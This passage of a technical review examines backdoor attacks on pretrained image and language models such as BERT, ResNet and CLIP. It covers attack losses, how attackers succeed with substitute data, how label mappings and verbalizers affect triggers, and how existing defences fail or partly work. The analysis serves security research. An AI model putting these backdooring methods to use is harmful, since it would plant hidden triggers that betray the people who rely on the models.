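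The attacker also needs far less data than the victim. Jin and colleagues varied the attacker's dataset from 3,000 to 73,000 pictures of house numbers, while the victim always fine-tuned on about 600,000 pictures. The ASR was 55.29% with the smallest set and 51.79% with the largest. Although training on 512,000 texts neutralised Shen and colleagues' earlier attack on language models, Jin's results show that a large training set doesn't reliably remove every backdoor.

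The quality of the simulation matters more. The ASR was 38.26% when the simulated victims had learned from only a tenth of the house-number data and 25.75% when they had too little training, compared with 50.83% for a better set of simulated victims.

### Sentiment, abuse and spam

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) had already compared attackers who have the victim's dataset (full data knowledge) with attackers who have a dataset for a similar task from another source (domain shift). The paper introduced RIPPLES, the attack that Shen and colleagues used as a baseline. In both settings, the victim fine-tunes all the weights of BERT.

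Their method helps to explain why approximate data can be enough. When the victim takes one small training step, the attacker's loss changes by roughly

- − η · ( ∇L_P · ∇L_FT )

L_P is the loss for the backdoor, L_FT is the loss for the victim's task, and ∇ marks their gradients. If the product of the gradients is negative, fine-tuning raises L_P and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor. The attacker therefore trains the model on

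- L_P + λ · max( 0, − ∇L_P · ∇L_FT )

which adds a penalty whenever the two gradients conflict. An attacker without the victim's data computes L_FT on its own dataset instead. It doesn't need the victim's exact loss, only one whose gradient points in a similar enough direction. RIPPLES also starts the trigger word off with a representation like that of words associated with the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews.

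Kurita and colleagues measure success by the label flip rate (LFR), the share of texts outside the target class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is present. LFR is less strict than Flip-ASR because it also counts texts that the model would have misclassified without the trigger. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for abuse and spam. Macro F1 is an average over the two classes that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. All values are percentages.

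| Victim's task | Attacker's data | BadNets, LFR | BadNets, clean score | RIPPLES, LFR | RIPPLES, clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The victim's | 100 | 91.5 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment | IMDb reviews | 14.5 | 83.1 | 100 | 92.2 |
| Sentiment | Yelp reviews | 100 | 90.8 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 100 | 91.4 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Abusive language | The victim's | 99.2 | 78.3 | 100 | 79.3 |
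| Abusive language | Jigsaw | 74.2 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 80.7 |
| Abusive language | Twitter | 79.5 | 77.3 | 100 | 80.9 |
| Spam | The victim's | 97.1 | 41.0 | 57.8 | 98.8 |
| Spam | Lingspam | 97.3 | 41.0 | 60.5 | 68.8 |

For sentiment and abusive language, RIPPLES worked almost as well with another dataset as with the victim's own. An attacker can't easily judge by subject matter which dataset will be close enough. When the victim's data were sentences from film reviews, the simpler BadNets attack failed with IMDb film reviews but succeeded with reviews of businesses and products.

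Spam filters were harder to attack. With the victim's own emails, RIPPLES let 57.8% of spam through and hardly affected the filter otherwise. When the attacker used Lingspam instead, the LFR was about the same, but the clean score fell to 68.8%, compared with 99.0% for an honest model, which a customer would probably notice. BadNets had the highest LFR on spam, but its clean score of 41.0% suggests that the filter let almost everything through, so, as with UTKFace, much of its apparent success probably had nothing to do with the trigger.

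Having the victim's data also made the attack more effective when the victim fine-tuned more aggressively, with larger training steps on smaller batches. For sentiment, the LFR of RIPPLES was then 63.1% with the victim's data and between 50.0% and 55.8% with the other datasets. The first comparison did not show this difference because every LFR was already 100%.

These tests use only the kind of task that the attacker prepared for. RIPPLES became less effective when Shen and colleagues moved it from a sentiment task to an abusive-language task.

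### Models that describe pictures

Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, attack models that caption images or answer questions about them. When an image contains a small pattern of pixels, the backdoored model inserts a fixed phrase into an otherwise sensible caption. The attacker has the trained model but not its training data, and uses 3,000 public image-text pairs instead.

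Even with different data, ordinary training on the 3,000 pairs and their triggered copies was enough to plant the response to the trigger, with an ASR of 99.9%. But the model also inserted the phrase into 62.7% of its captions for clean pictures, so anyone who used it would have noticed. Lyu and colleagues then added a loss that keeps the altered model's outputs for clean pictures close to the original's. By itself, this addition removed the backdoor along with the unwanted captions. A combination of losses, with a changing balance between clean and triggered examples, kept the ASR at 99.9% and reduced the unwanted captions to zero.

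This fits BadBone's results with other datasets, where clean accuracy fell more than the targeted ASR. The attacker can choose the trigger and teach the model a single response to it, but correct behaviour on clean inputs depends on the task and its data. If the victim fine-tunes all the weights, the victim's own data can repair clean behaviour, but the backdoor may be lost, as with the handwritten digits. The spam filter is a partial exception, because fine-tuning didn't fully repair its clean behaviour.

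### What "out-of-distribution" covers

These papers use the term differently. Yang and colleagues mean that the provider's pictures differ from the victim's. Lyu and colleagues mean that the attacker's data differ from the original model's training data. In Jin and colleagues' hospital test, the new slides differ from those the victim trained on. Only the first difference is directly relevant to whether a malicious provider needs the customer's data.

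There is fairly good evidence that, when the victim fine-tunes the model, an attacker can succeed using a public dataset other than the victim's if the task is similar, the target class means the same thing and the inputs look alike. The UC Merced test also suggests that the other classes can differ. There is no evidence that a targeted attack of this kind carries over to an unrelated task, and Jin and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does.

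The evidence for BadBone is much thinner. Yang and colleagues write that their attack also works when the attacker can't obtain the training data for the task, but they support this with one pair of datasets, one small backbone and an ASR that may be a misprint. The datasets also contain ordinary photographs of cars and animals, which are among the easiest pictures to find substitutes for. A hospital's scans or a factory's pictures of faulty parts may have no public equivalent, and nobody has tested BadBone with a poor substitute for such data. The test also kept the customer's classes in the customer's order, so a provider who has never seen the customer's pictures would still need to know the label set.

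## How outputs are mapped to labels, and what that does to the attack

When Yang and colleagues prepared BadBone with STL-10 pictures, they renumbered the classes to match the customer's list. The numbering matters because BadBone ties the trigger to one of the backbone's outputs, which has no meaning in the customer's task until somebody assigns it to a class. If a customer assigns the outputs differently, the trigger might cause a different wrong answer or no error at all.

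### From 1,000 scores to ten

Customers who use visual prompts keep the backbone's final layer, so they need a label mapping to turn an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 scores into scores for their own classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10. The two sets of classes don't match one to one. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, for example, but no general "dog" class.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, write a label mapping as a matrix, M, with a row for each output and a column for each downstream class:

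- z_c = sum over all outputs j of s_j · M_jc

Here s_j is the backbone's score for output j, and z_c is the resulting score for class c. The prompted model predicts the class with the highest z_c. For CIFAR-10, M has 1,000 rows and ten columns. In a one-to-one mapping, each column contains a single 1 and 999 zeros, so each class takes its score from one output and the other 990 outputs have no effect.

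### How customers choose a mapping

The easiest way to fill in the matrix is to ignore how the model responds to the pictures. Researchers call this random label mapping, but in practice they often pair class number i with output number i. CIFAR-10's airplanes, automobiles and birds then take their scores from the first three ImageNet classes, which are tench, goldfish and great white shark, so the visual prompt has to make pictures of automobiles score highly as goldfish.

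Frequent label mapping takes the model's responses into account. Before learning a prompt, the customer runs the training pictures through the backbone with a blank frame around them and records which output has the highest score for each picture. Each class then gets the output that came top most often:

- m(c) = the output j that most often has the highest score for pictures of class c

Two classes can't share an output, so some classes get a worse match. In one example from Cai and colleagues, "moving van" is the best match for CIFAR-10's automobile class, but it is already assigned to the truck class.

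Learning the prompt changes the scores, so a mapping counted beforehand can become outdated. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2022) compared the best matches for a set of flower pictures before and after prompt learning and found that several had changed. It therefore proposed iterative label mapping, in which the customer repeats the count with the current prompt after every pass through the training data, updates the mapping, and then adjusts the prompt to suit it. Most of the changes to the mapping happen in the early passes. The paired classes often look alike. For example, the score for spear thistles comes from "cardoon", and the score for marigolds comes from "orange".

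Cai and colleagues object that a one-to-one mapping wastes information. A picture of a dog may raise the scores of several breeds, but the mapping uses only one of them. In their method, Bayesian-guided label mapping, the matrix contains fractions. The customer again records the top output for every training picture, and then computes

- w_jc = (pictures of class c for which output j came top) / (all pictures for which output j came top + 1)

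This estimates how likely a picture is to belong to class c if output j has the highest score. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an output never has the highest score. The customer scales each column to add up to 1, uses the result as M, and recalculates it as the prompt changes. A variant called BLM+ also accounts for how confident the model is, and for tasks with many classes it counts several high-scoring outputs per picture instead of one.

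Finally, a customer can treat M as an extra layer and train its numbers along with the prompt. This is close to training a new final layer, except that M receives the backbone's 1,000 scores instead of its internal features.

Cai and colleagues compared these methods on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage accuracy with a frame-shaped prompt. The figures for the random, frequent and iterative methods match those Chen and colleagues published earlier.

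| Task | Classes | Random | Frequent | Iterative | Bayesian | BLM+ | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| SVHN | 10 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| OxfordPets | 37 | 9.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 12.9 | 18.1 | 24.8 | 29.6 | 30.6 | 46.7 |
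| Flowers102 | 102 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 44.4 | 50.1 | 76.7 |
| Mean of 12 datasets | | 27.2 | 37.2 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 56.3 |

The three ten-class tasks are the ones Yang and colleagues used for BadBone. On these, the best counting method is only 1.7 to 4.3 points more accurate than a random mapping, so a customer loses little by accepting an arbitrary one. On OxfordPets, the difference is 61 points. Many of the breeds in that dataset are also ImageNet classes, and a random mapping discards what the model has learned about them. A customer with dozens of classes would have a good reason to replace the provider's mapping.

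The gap between mapping methods also depends on the shape of the prompt. When Cai and colleagues laid the prompt over the whole picture, BLM+ reached 75.7% on CIFAR-10 and iterative mapping reached 68.9%, a gap of 6.8 points. The gap was only 1.3 points when the prompt was a frame around the picture.

A backdoored backbone may give customers less reason to try another mapping. BadBone's extra training on the task brought ResNet18 to about 86% on CIFAR-10 with an arbitrary mapping, well above every method in the table. The results aren't directly comparable, since a clean ResNet18 with an arbitrary mapping was about 9 points less accurate in Yang and colleagues' tests than in the table. But a customer who gets 86% by following the instructions probably won't look for a better mapping. If the provider had only STL-10 pictures, the customer would see no such gain and might well try other mappings.

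Medical research institutes, which Yang and colleagues name as possible victims, may sometimes gain little from changing the mapping. Chen and colleagues tested three mappings on ABIDE, a very small medical dataset that represents connections between brain regions as images. On ResNet-18, accuracy was 74.0% with random mapping, 73.1% with frequent mapping and 76.9% with iterative mapping. The standard deviations were about 2 points, so these differences may be mostly noise. All three mappings were more accurate than fine-tuning the whole model, which reached 60.6%, but fine-tuning was more accurate on the two larger backbones.

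### The mapping that BadBone relies on

In BadBone, the provider chooses a one-to-one mapping from outputs to labels before preparing the backdoor, and the victim uses the same mapping in all the experiments. Yang and colleagues don't report testing how much a different mapping would weaken the attack.

The attack's effect on a customer with a different mapping is hard to predict, because the losses for the victim's task depend only on the ten outputs in the victim's mapping and ignore the other 990. If the attack's target class is automobile, which takes its score from output 1, the triggered loss is low when output 1 is higher than the nine other mapped outputs. Training can achieve this by raising output 1, lowering the other nine, or both. The triggered loss doesn't control how the trigger affects the 990 unmapped outputs, which the other customer may be using.

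### An example with six outputs and three classes

Suppose a backbone has six outputs, and the customer wants to sort pictures into automobiles, birds and ships. The provider recommends outputs 1, 2 and 3 for these classes and wants every triggered picture to be classified as an automobile. Assume that the trigger raises output 1 and leaves the other scores alone. For one picture of a bird, the backbone gives these scores:

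| Picture | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| With the trigger | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The next table shows what happens under three different mappings. The scores are in the order automobile, bird, ship.

| Outputs used for automobile, bird, ship | Scores without the trigger | Answer | Scores with the trigger | Answer |
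|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (recommended) | 2, 7, 1 | Bird | 9, 7, 1 | Automobile |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 7, 2 | Bird | 1, 7, 9 | Ship |
| 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 0 | Bird | 3, 4, 0 | Bird |

With the recommended mapping, the targeted attack succeeds. If output 1 stands for ships, the trigger causes an error, but not the one the provider wanted. If no class uses output 1, the trigger has no effect, even though output 1 still has the highest score of all six. The clean picture gets the right answer under every mapping, so the customer can't use it to tell which mapping is safe.

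The example leaves out that each customer would learn a new prompt to suit the mapping, which would change the scores. Learning this prompt could be difficult on a backdoored backbone. The provider has trained the backbone to score pictures of cars highly on output 1, so a customer who assigns cars to output 3 needs a prompt that overrides this training. Clean accuracy might suffer, and the customer might then return to the recommended mapping because it works better.

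### Could a customer arrive at the provider's mapping by counting?

A customer who rejects the provider's mapping would probably do better to count the model's responses than to pick outputs at random. But the count uses the provider's altered backbone, which the clean loss has trained to favour output 1 over the other mapped outputs for pictures of automobiles. The customer might therefore match automobiles to output 1 and arrive at the provider's mapping anyway. Yang and colleagues don't test this inference.

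To see how this could happen, suppose the customer in the six-output example has 100 clean pictures of each class. The customer adds the current prompt to each picture and counts how often each output comes top:

| True class | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 80 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Bird | 3 | 78 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
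| Ship | 4 | 2 | 75 | 5 | 1 | 13 |

Iterative mapping would choose outputs 1, 2 and 3, exactly as the provider recommended, and the trigger would turn the bird into an automobile.

With Bayesian-guided mapping, the trigger still works, but only narrowly. Output 1 scored highest for 87 pictures, 80 of them automobiles, so its w is 80/88, or 0.91. Output 4 scored highest for only 18 pictures, but 12 of them were automobiles, so its w is also high, at 12/19, or 0.63. After scaling, output 1 has 51% of the weight in the automobile column and output 4 has 36%. The triggered bird scores 5.9 as an automobile and 5.4 as a bird, compared with 9 and 7 under the one-to-one mapping.

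A weaker trigger could therefore fail. If it raised output 1 only to 7.5, the one-to-one mapping would still give "automobile", but the Bayesian mapping would give "bird". Spreading the weight over several outputs might offer some protection even when the count favours the provider's outputs.

The invented counts assume that the provider's outputs score higher than all the others, which may not be true of a real backbone. BadBone's clean loss compares only the ten mapped outputs, whereas a frequency count covers all 1,000. The pre-training loss also keeps training the backbone to recognise ImageNet's own vehicles. For a picture of a car, output 1 could easily score higher than the nine other mapped outputs but lower than "sports car" or "moving van". A customer who used a frequency count would then choose one of those, as with a backbone from an honest provider, and might leave output 1 out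 of the mapping.

Frequent mapping also differs in that the customer counts which outputs come top before learning a prompt. The provider trained the backbone on the task with a prompt in place, so the backbone may respond differently without one. Yang and colleagues tested the backbone without a prompt, but only on ImageNet pictures with the trigger added. Output 1 came top for 0.10% of these, which matches both the rate for a clean backbone and the share of ImageNet test pictures that belong to that class. The test doesn't show which output would come top for a CIFAR-10 picture without a prompt.

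There is also a problem with the figures from this test. Yang and colleagues report that the backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 24.16% of the triggered ImageNet pictures, exactly the same percentage as the clean model. But the backdoored model misclassified 27.97% of ImageNet pictures without the trigger (its accuracy was 72.03%). A white square should not make a model more accurate, so the 24.16% reported for the backdoored model may come from the clean one. If so, the evidence that the backdoor stays inactive without a prompt is weaker than it seems.

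The result of iterative mapping is harder to predict. The early counts might select ordinary vehicle classes. The customer would then adjust the prompt to raise those outputs, making later counts more likely to select them again. Alternatively, the prompt might bring out what the provider taught the backbone, and later counts might switch to the provider's outputs. The BadBone tests with patch-shaped prompts make the switch more plausible, because they suggest that the backbone doesn't need the exact prompt it was prepared for.

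Cai and colleagues' results also suggest that the timing of the count can matter a lot. With Bayesian-guided mapping, accuracy on house numbers was 64.6% with a single count before prompt learning and 74.5% with repeated counts. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only 2.8 points. The prompt seems to change the backbone's responses more when the pictures look less like ImageNet photographs, so a result for one task might not apply to another.

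A trained layer might restore the backdoor even if the provider's outputs are never the highest. If output 1 is consistently higher for automobiles than for other pictures, the layer can learn from clean data to associate a high score there with "automobile". The trigger would then make the model predict the target class. Customers also unknowingly complete the backdoor in the latent backdoor attack described by Yao and colleagues. But the layer also learns from the other 999 outputs, which might outweigh output 1.

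### An experiment to settle the question

Researchers could test all of this fairly cheaply, because Yang and colleagues have published their code. At the speed they report, 100 passes of prompt learning would take about 50 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The experiment would start with a backdoored backbone and a clean one, and learn new prompts on both with each of these mappings:

- the provider's recommended mapping
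- the same ten outputs, assigned to the classes in a different order
- ten outputs that the provider didn't use
- mappings from the frequent, iterative and Bayesian methods
- a trained layer

For each prompted model, the researchers would measure the clean accuracy and the Flip-ASR for the provider's target class. They would also check whether the trigger favours some other class, and how many classes were assigned the provider's outputs. They would need to repeat the experiment several times because prompt learning results vary between runs. Including a task such as OxfordPets would be useful, because customers with many classes have the most to gain from another mapping.

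If the counting methods selected the same outputs as the provider and Flip-ASR stayed high, BadBone would no longer depend on the customer following the recommended mapping. If Flip-ASR fell to the level of the clean backbone while accuracy stayed acceptable, choosing a different mapping would be a simple defence. If every other mapping had poor accuracy on the backdoored backbone, customers could avoid the backdoor only by accepting a worse model, and many would probably go back to the provider's mapping.

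Even a successful defence of this kind might not last. The provider needs to know the mapping in advance, and the easiest way to do that is to recommend one. But a provider with pictures similar to the customer's can also run the same count on its own backbone and get a good idea of which mapping the customer will choose.

### When a service chooses the mapping

In BadVisualPrompt, the malicious service learns the prompt itself and can choose a mapping to go with it, so the mapping isn't an obstacle. Huang and colleagues paired class i with output i in most of their experiments, but for CLIP they wrote a short text for each class. If the customer changed the mapping afterwards, the prompt would no longer fit it, and both clean accuracy and the attack's success would fall.

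Huang and colleagues also tried frequency-based mapping and report that the attack again weakened as the trigger moved away from the prompt, but they give no figures. If this is right, an arbitrary mapping isn't the cause of that weakness. The result has little bearing on BadBone because, in their experiment, the backbone was clean and the attacker made the prompt.

### Words that stand for classes

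CLIP uses a description of each class instead of an arbitrary mapping, but the wording still affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues used their iterative method to choose among 81 sentence templates, such as "a close-up photo of a" followed by the class name. This raised accuracy from 70.0% to 83.7% on Flowers102, but only from 93.9% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10. As with ordinary classifiers, the choice mattered much more for the task with many classes.

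Customers need a similar mapping when they classify text by having a language model such as BERT fill in a blank. To classify a film review, a customer might add the sentence "It was a ___ movie" and compare the model's scores for "good" and "bad" in the blank. The model scores all of the tens of thousands of entries in its vocabulary, but the customer uses only two of those scores. The rule that matches words to classes is called a verbalizer. An attacker who doesn't know the verbalizer is in much the same position as a BadBone provider who doesn't know the label mapping.

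Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, designed an attack, BToP, that doesn't require the attacker to know these words. It resembles Shen and colleagues' attack, but it changes the model's internal output at the blank instead of its summary of the text. The attacker trains the model on

- L = L_P + L_B

L_P is the ordinary loss for predicting missing words. L_B is the average distance, when a trigger is present, between the model's output at the blank and a fixed vector the attacker chose for that trigger. The attack uses six triggers, whose vectors form three pairs of opposites, like Shen and colleagues' V and −V. Changing the label words might therefore change which trigger leads to which class, but the attacker would still have a good chance of reaching both classes.

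The victims fine-tuned the model on small datasets, usually with 16 examples per class. On six tasks, including detecting fake news and hate speech, the average ASR was between 98.1% and 100%. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of the six triggers changes a correct answer, so these figures don't measure how often the attacker can get a particular answer. Trying several triggers also makes it easier to change an answer by luck, but on a clean model the best of three random three-word phrases changed only 4.0% to 21.0% of correct answers, depending on the task.

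In these experiments, each task had four templates (the sentence around the blank) but only one verbalizer (the words that stood for the classes, such as "real" and "fake" for news). The results are good evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the template. The attack's design makes it plausible that it would also survive a change of verbalizer, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure this.

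Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *NOTABLE*, instead try to guess the verbalizer's words. They start with five words that earlier researchers had often used in verbalizers. To find more, they train a simple classifier on the model's output at the blank, use it to score the whole vocabulary, and keep the 25 highest-scoring words. They then train the model to predict words with a chosen meaning, such as "yes" and "good", whenever the trigger is present. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact verbalizer as long as the customer chooses words with a similar meaning.

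Mei and colleagues planted the backdoor using business reviews and a question-answering dataset. The victims then retrained the model on six other tasks, ranging from judging film reviews to answering yes-or-no questions. The attack success rate was above 90% on all six, for both BERT and a smaller version of it.

Mei and colleagues also compared their attack, NOTABLE, with BToP. The two did about equally well with handwritten prompts. With prompts found by an algorithm, BToP became noticeably weaker, especially on yes-or-no questions, while NOTABLE's ASR stayed high. This supports the idea of tying the trigger to meanings, although the comparison changes the whole prompting method, so it doesn't isolate the verbalizer's effect. Mei and colleagues also write that BToP requires victims to use prompts the attacker has specified. This seems to overstate the requirement, since Xu and colleagues'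 attacker has no access to the victim's task and the attack worked with all four templates.

A verbalizer is easier to guess than an arbitrary label mapping. Someone who classifies reviews will probably choose "good" or a similar word for the positive class, but a customer has no similar reason to map automobiles to output 1. A provider who can't recommend a mapping would have to rely on customers who choose one by counting, because their choices are more predictable.

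An attacker using NOTABLE can also correct a wrong guess after the customer deploys the model. Mei and colleagues describe an attacker who plants several triggers with different meanings, submits a few texts containing each one, and sees which trigger produces the desired answer. BadBone, as Yang and colleagues tested it, has one trigger and one target output. If the customer assigned that output to ships, the provider could learn this by submitting a few pictures containing the trigger, but couldn't use the trigger to make the model answer "automobile".

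## What the victim's expertise changes

Yang and colleagues expect customers to keep the recommended label mapping because BadBone targets people without advanced knowledge of machine learning. They cite earlier attack papers that assume similar victims, but no study of how such customers behave.

Assuming that the victim lacks expertise means assuming that the victim trusts the provider, follows the provider's instructions, and doesn't test the model well enough to find the backdoor. These don't have to go together. A skilled customer may trust the provider, and a customer with no training in machine learning may hire someone to test the model.

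### Trusting the provider

Experts also trust suppliers, and nearly half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tuned third-party models. But a customer with limited expertise can't easily choose a backbone alone and has to ask for advice, which is also how the provider learns the task.

BadBone fails if the customer takes the advice but downloads the recommended model from its original publisher, because the provider has no other access to the customer's system. The attack works only if the customer accepts the provider's copy or the model isn't available anywhere else.

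### Following the instructions

The provider's instructions cover the label mapping and how to learn the prompt. The customer could plausibly keep the mapping, at least for tasks with few classes, where another mapping would help little. It is harder to explain why the customer would use a visual prompt at all.

To learn a prompt, the customer has to run a training program on thousands of labelled pictures. Someone who can do that can also train a new final layer, which takes less computing and which Bahng and colleagues found to be far more accurate on an ordinary classifier. BadBone's victim has to be skilled enough to learn a prompt but not know that a prompt is usually the worse choice for this kind of model. A customer who only runs the provider's program might fit.

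It isn't clear what would happen if the customer trained a new final layer on the backdoored backbone, and Yang and colleagues didn't test this. The weights that respond to the trigger would stay in place, but the customer would discard the output that the provider tied to the trigger.

### Accuracy that looks too good

A customer who does follow the instructions gets a warning sign from the model's accuracy. With a visual prompt, the backdoored ResNet50 reaches 91.04% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.58% for a clean one. The backdoored model's ImageNet accuracy is about four points lower than the clean model's.

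A customer who looks only at the first figure, 91%, will be pleased, but one who knows the research would be suspicious, because that is better than Bahng and colleagues achieved by training a new final layer on the same kind of model. A general-purpose backbone is unlikely to do that well when the only addition is a frame of pixels around the picture, so somebody has probably trained it on pictures like the customer's.

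A customer who doesn't know the research can still find this out by following the provider's instructions again with a public ResNet50, which takes some computing time but no new skill.

The provider could explain the difference by saying that it tuned the backbone for the customer's field. This would be true, since the clean loss does that, and it would also explain the lower ImageNet accuracy, because specialising a model often reduces its general ability. An honest provider's tuned model could look much the same. The ResNet18 that Yang and colleagues trained with only the clean loss was highly accurate on CIFAR-10 and had no backdoor. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the model was trained on the task, which may be innocent.

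The explanation is less convincing from a provider that has described its model as a standard public one. Before mentioning any results, a customer could ask what the provider trained the model on.

Normal accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor either. With STL-10 as the shadow dataset, the backdoored ResNet18 was no more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a clean one. The only remaining sign was its lower ImageNet accuracy, 66.37% instead of 69.76%.

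### Six defences against BadBone

Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so an expert's advantage would have to come from specialised tools. Yang and colleagues tried six such tools on models they had backdoored for CIFAR-10. Three are meant to detect a backdoor and three to remove one.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can force the model to choose | Judged all six models clean, with scores of 1.03 to 1.45 (2 is the threshold for an alarm) |
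| ABS | Stimulates neurons and checks whether any of them controls the answer | Judged all six models clean |
| MNTD | Trains classifiers to recognise backdoored models by their outputs | 2% to 40% of the classifiers flagged the ResNet models, and 98% to 100% flagged the BiT models |
| NAD | Retrains the backbone on clean pictures | ASR of 99.10% on ResNet50 afterwards |
| CLP | Removes parts of the network that could react strongly to small changes | Removed the backdoor from ResNet18, but clean accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
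| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor from a finished model | Didn't remove it from ResNet18, and clean accuracy fell to 13.94% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that these defences are largely ineffective. That is fair for most of them, but the CLP result is better than it looks. A clean ResNet18 with a visual prompt has an accuracy of 54.10%, so CLP left the customer with roughly the accuracy an honest provider would have delivered. The 25 points that the customer lost had come from the provider's extra training.

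The test covered only one model, so it doesn't show that CLP is a dependable defence. When Zhang and colleagues applied CLP to other backdoored encoders and classifiers, with settings from very strict to very lenient, no setting gave both a low attack success rate and a high clean accuracy.

MNTD's success with the BiT models is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues report how many of the 50 classifiers flagged each backdoored model, but not how many would flag a clean BiT model with a prompt. If the classifiers flag every BiT model, the 98% and 100% results are not evidence that they can detect the backdoors.

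The test of Neural Cleanse was partly unfair because three of the six models had untargeted backdoors, which make a model classify inputs from each class as the next class on the list. Neural Cleanse looks for one class that stands out from the others, and these models may not have one.

NAD lowered the backdoored ResNet50's clean accuracy from 91.04% to 81.72%, but the targeted attack worked as well as before. NAD reduced the untargeted attack's misclassification rate only from 94.88% to 86.72%.

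Yang and colleagues argue that the defences fail because the backdoor stays inactive unless both the prompt and the trigger are present. This could explain why NAD failed, since they applied it to the backbone without a prompt. But they applied Neural Cleanse and ABS to the prompted model, where the prompt is always present, so the argument can't explain those failures. The reason for them is unknown, and a different detector might succeed.

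A customer with limited expertise couldn't have run most of these tests. For MNTD alone, Yang and colleagues trained 400 models, half of them with backdoors, as training data for its classifiers. But an expert who ran all six tests on the backdoored ResNet50 would have learned little more than the non-expert, because both detectors that returned a verdict classified it as clean and few of MNTD's classifiers flagged the targeted version.

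### Is the backdoor inactive without a prompt?

The claim that the backdoor needs a prompt matters to anyone who wants to test the backbone by itself. It rests on a test by Yang and colleagues that used ImageNet pictures with the trigger, a white square. The backdoored ResNet50 supposedly made exactly as many errors on these pictures as the clean one, and fewer than it makes without the square.

The other two models have the same problem, with error rates of 30.62% for both versions of ResNet18 and 26.44% for both versions of BiT. Three exact matches are very unlikely for models whose weights differ. ResNet18's shared figure is closer to the clean model's error rate on ImageNet pictures without the square (30.24%) than to that of the backdoored versions (about 34%).

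Most likely, a mistake in the evaluation or in the table caused the clean models' results to appear twice. If so, the ASR of 0.10% that Yang and colleagues cite as confirmation that the backdoor stays dormant is also doubtful.

The claim may still be true, but no reliable measurement supports it. The published loss doesn't guarantee it either, because the ImageNet pictures the provider trains on don't carry the trigger.

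The test would be easy to repeat. On a clean ResNet50, the white square raises the ImageNet error rate from 23.85% to 24.16%. If it raised the backdoored backbone's error rate much more, that would mean the backdoor is partly active without a prompt. A model hub or a security firm might then find it once, before any customer adapts the model.

### Who does the testing?

Tests of BadVisualPrompt, the attack in which a service sells a backdoored prompt, show that detection can depend heavily on who does the testing. Huang and colleagues made 340 backdoored prompts and 340 clean ones for CLIP on CIFAR-10, and trained two detectors to tell them apart. One was MNTD, which uses the prompted model's outputs, and the other was a small image classifier whose only input is the prompt on a black background.

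MNTD had an AUC of 1.0, meaning it ranked every backdoored prompt as more suspicious than every clean one, and the image classifier classified every prompt correctly. In a harder test, the detectors were trained only on backdoors with the trigger in the bottom right corner and tested on backdoors with the trigger elsewhere. MNTD's AUC was 0.995, and the image classifier again made no errors.

MNTD may have done better here than on BadBone's ResNet models because it was trained on examples of the attack it had to detect. For BadBone, it appears to have been trained on backdoored models of a more conventional kind.

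The detectors need about 60 training prompts to become reliable. Huang and colleagues consider this infeasible for customers with limited resources, who wouldn't need to buy a prompt if they could make 60. Learning one CIFAR-10 prompt took them about seven hours, so learning 60 one after another would take about 420 hours, or two and a half weeks.

The customer could leave this work to a security firm or a marketplace for prompts, which could train a detector once and use it for many customers. For such an organisation, 420 hours is a modest amount of computing. It would first have to find out how widely one detector works, because Huang and colleagues tested theirs on a single task and a single model.

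This kind of detector wouldn't help against BadBone, because BadBone's victim makes the prompt honestly. A tester would need a collection of backdoored backbones instead. At the 11.5 hours that Yang and colleagues needed for a ResNet18, making 30 of them would take about 345 hours. Nobody has shown that 30 would be enough, but the time alone doesn't rule out this approach.

Huang and colleagues also tested defences that don't require a collection of prompts:

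- Neural Cleanse was unreliable. With its usual threshold, it either missed many backdoored prompts or, for CLIP, raised many false alarms.
- STRIP checks each incoming picture by blending it with others and seeing whether the answer stays the same. It missed at most 1.35% of triggered pictures and rejected at most 3.65% of clean ones. But against a weaker version of the attack, with an ASR of 61.56%, it missed 87.20%.
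- SentiNet looks for a small region that controls the answer. It missed no triggered pictures on ResNet50 but 35.20% on CLIP, and it rejected about a tenth of clean pictures.
- DAPAS cleans each picture before the model sees it. It lowered the ASR on ResNet50 from 99.96% to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 54.24% to 16.57%.
- Fine-Pruning, which here removed pixels from the prompt, weakened the backdoor in the three ordinary classifiers only when it also ruined their accuracy. With CLIP, accuracy stayed high even without any prompt at all.

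The last result gives CLIP users a simple defense, which is to discard a prompt they don't trust and use the model with text descriptions of the classes instead.

### T-Core: rebuilding from trusted parts

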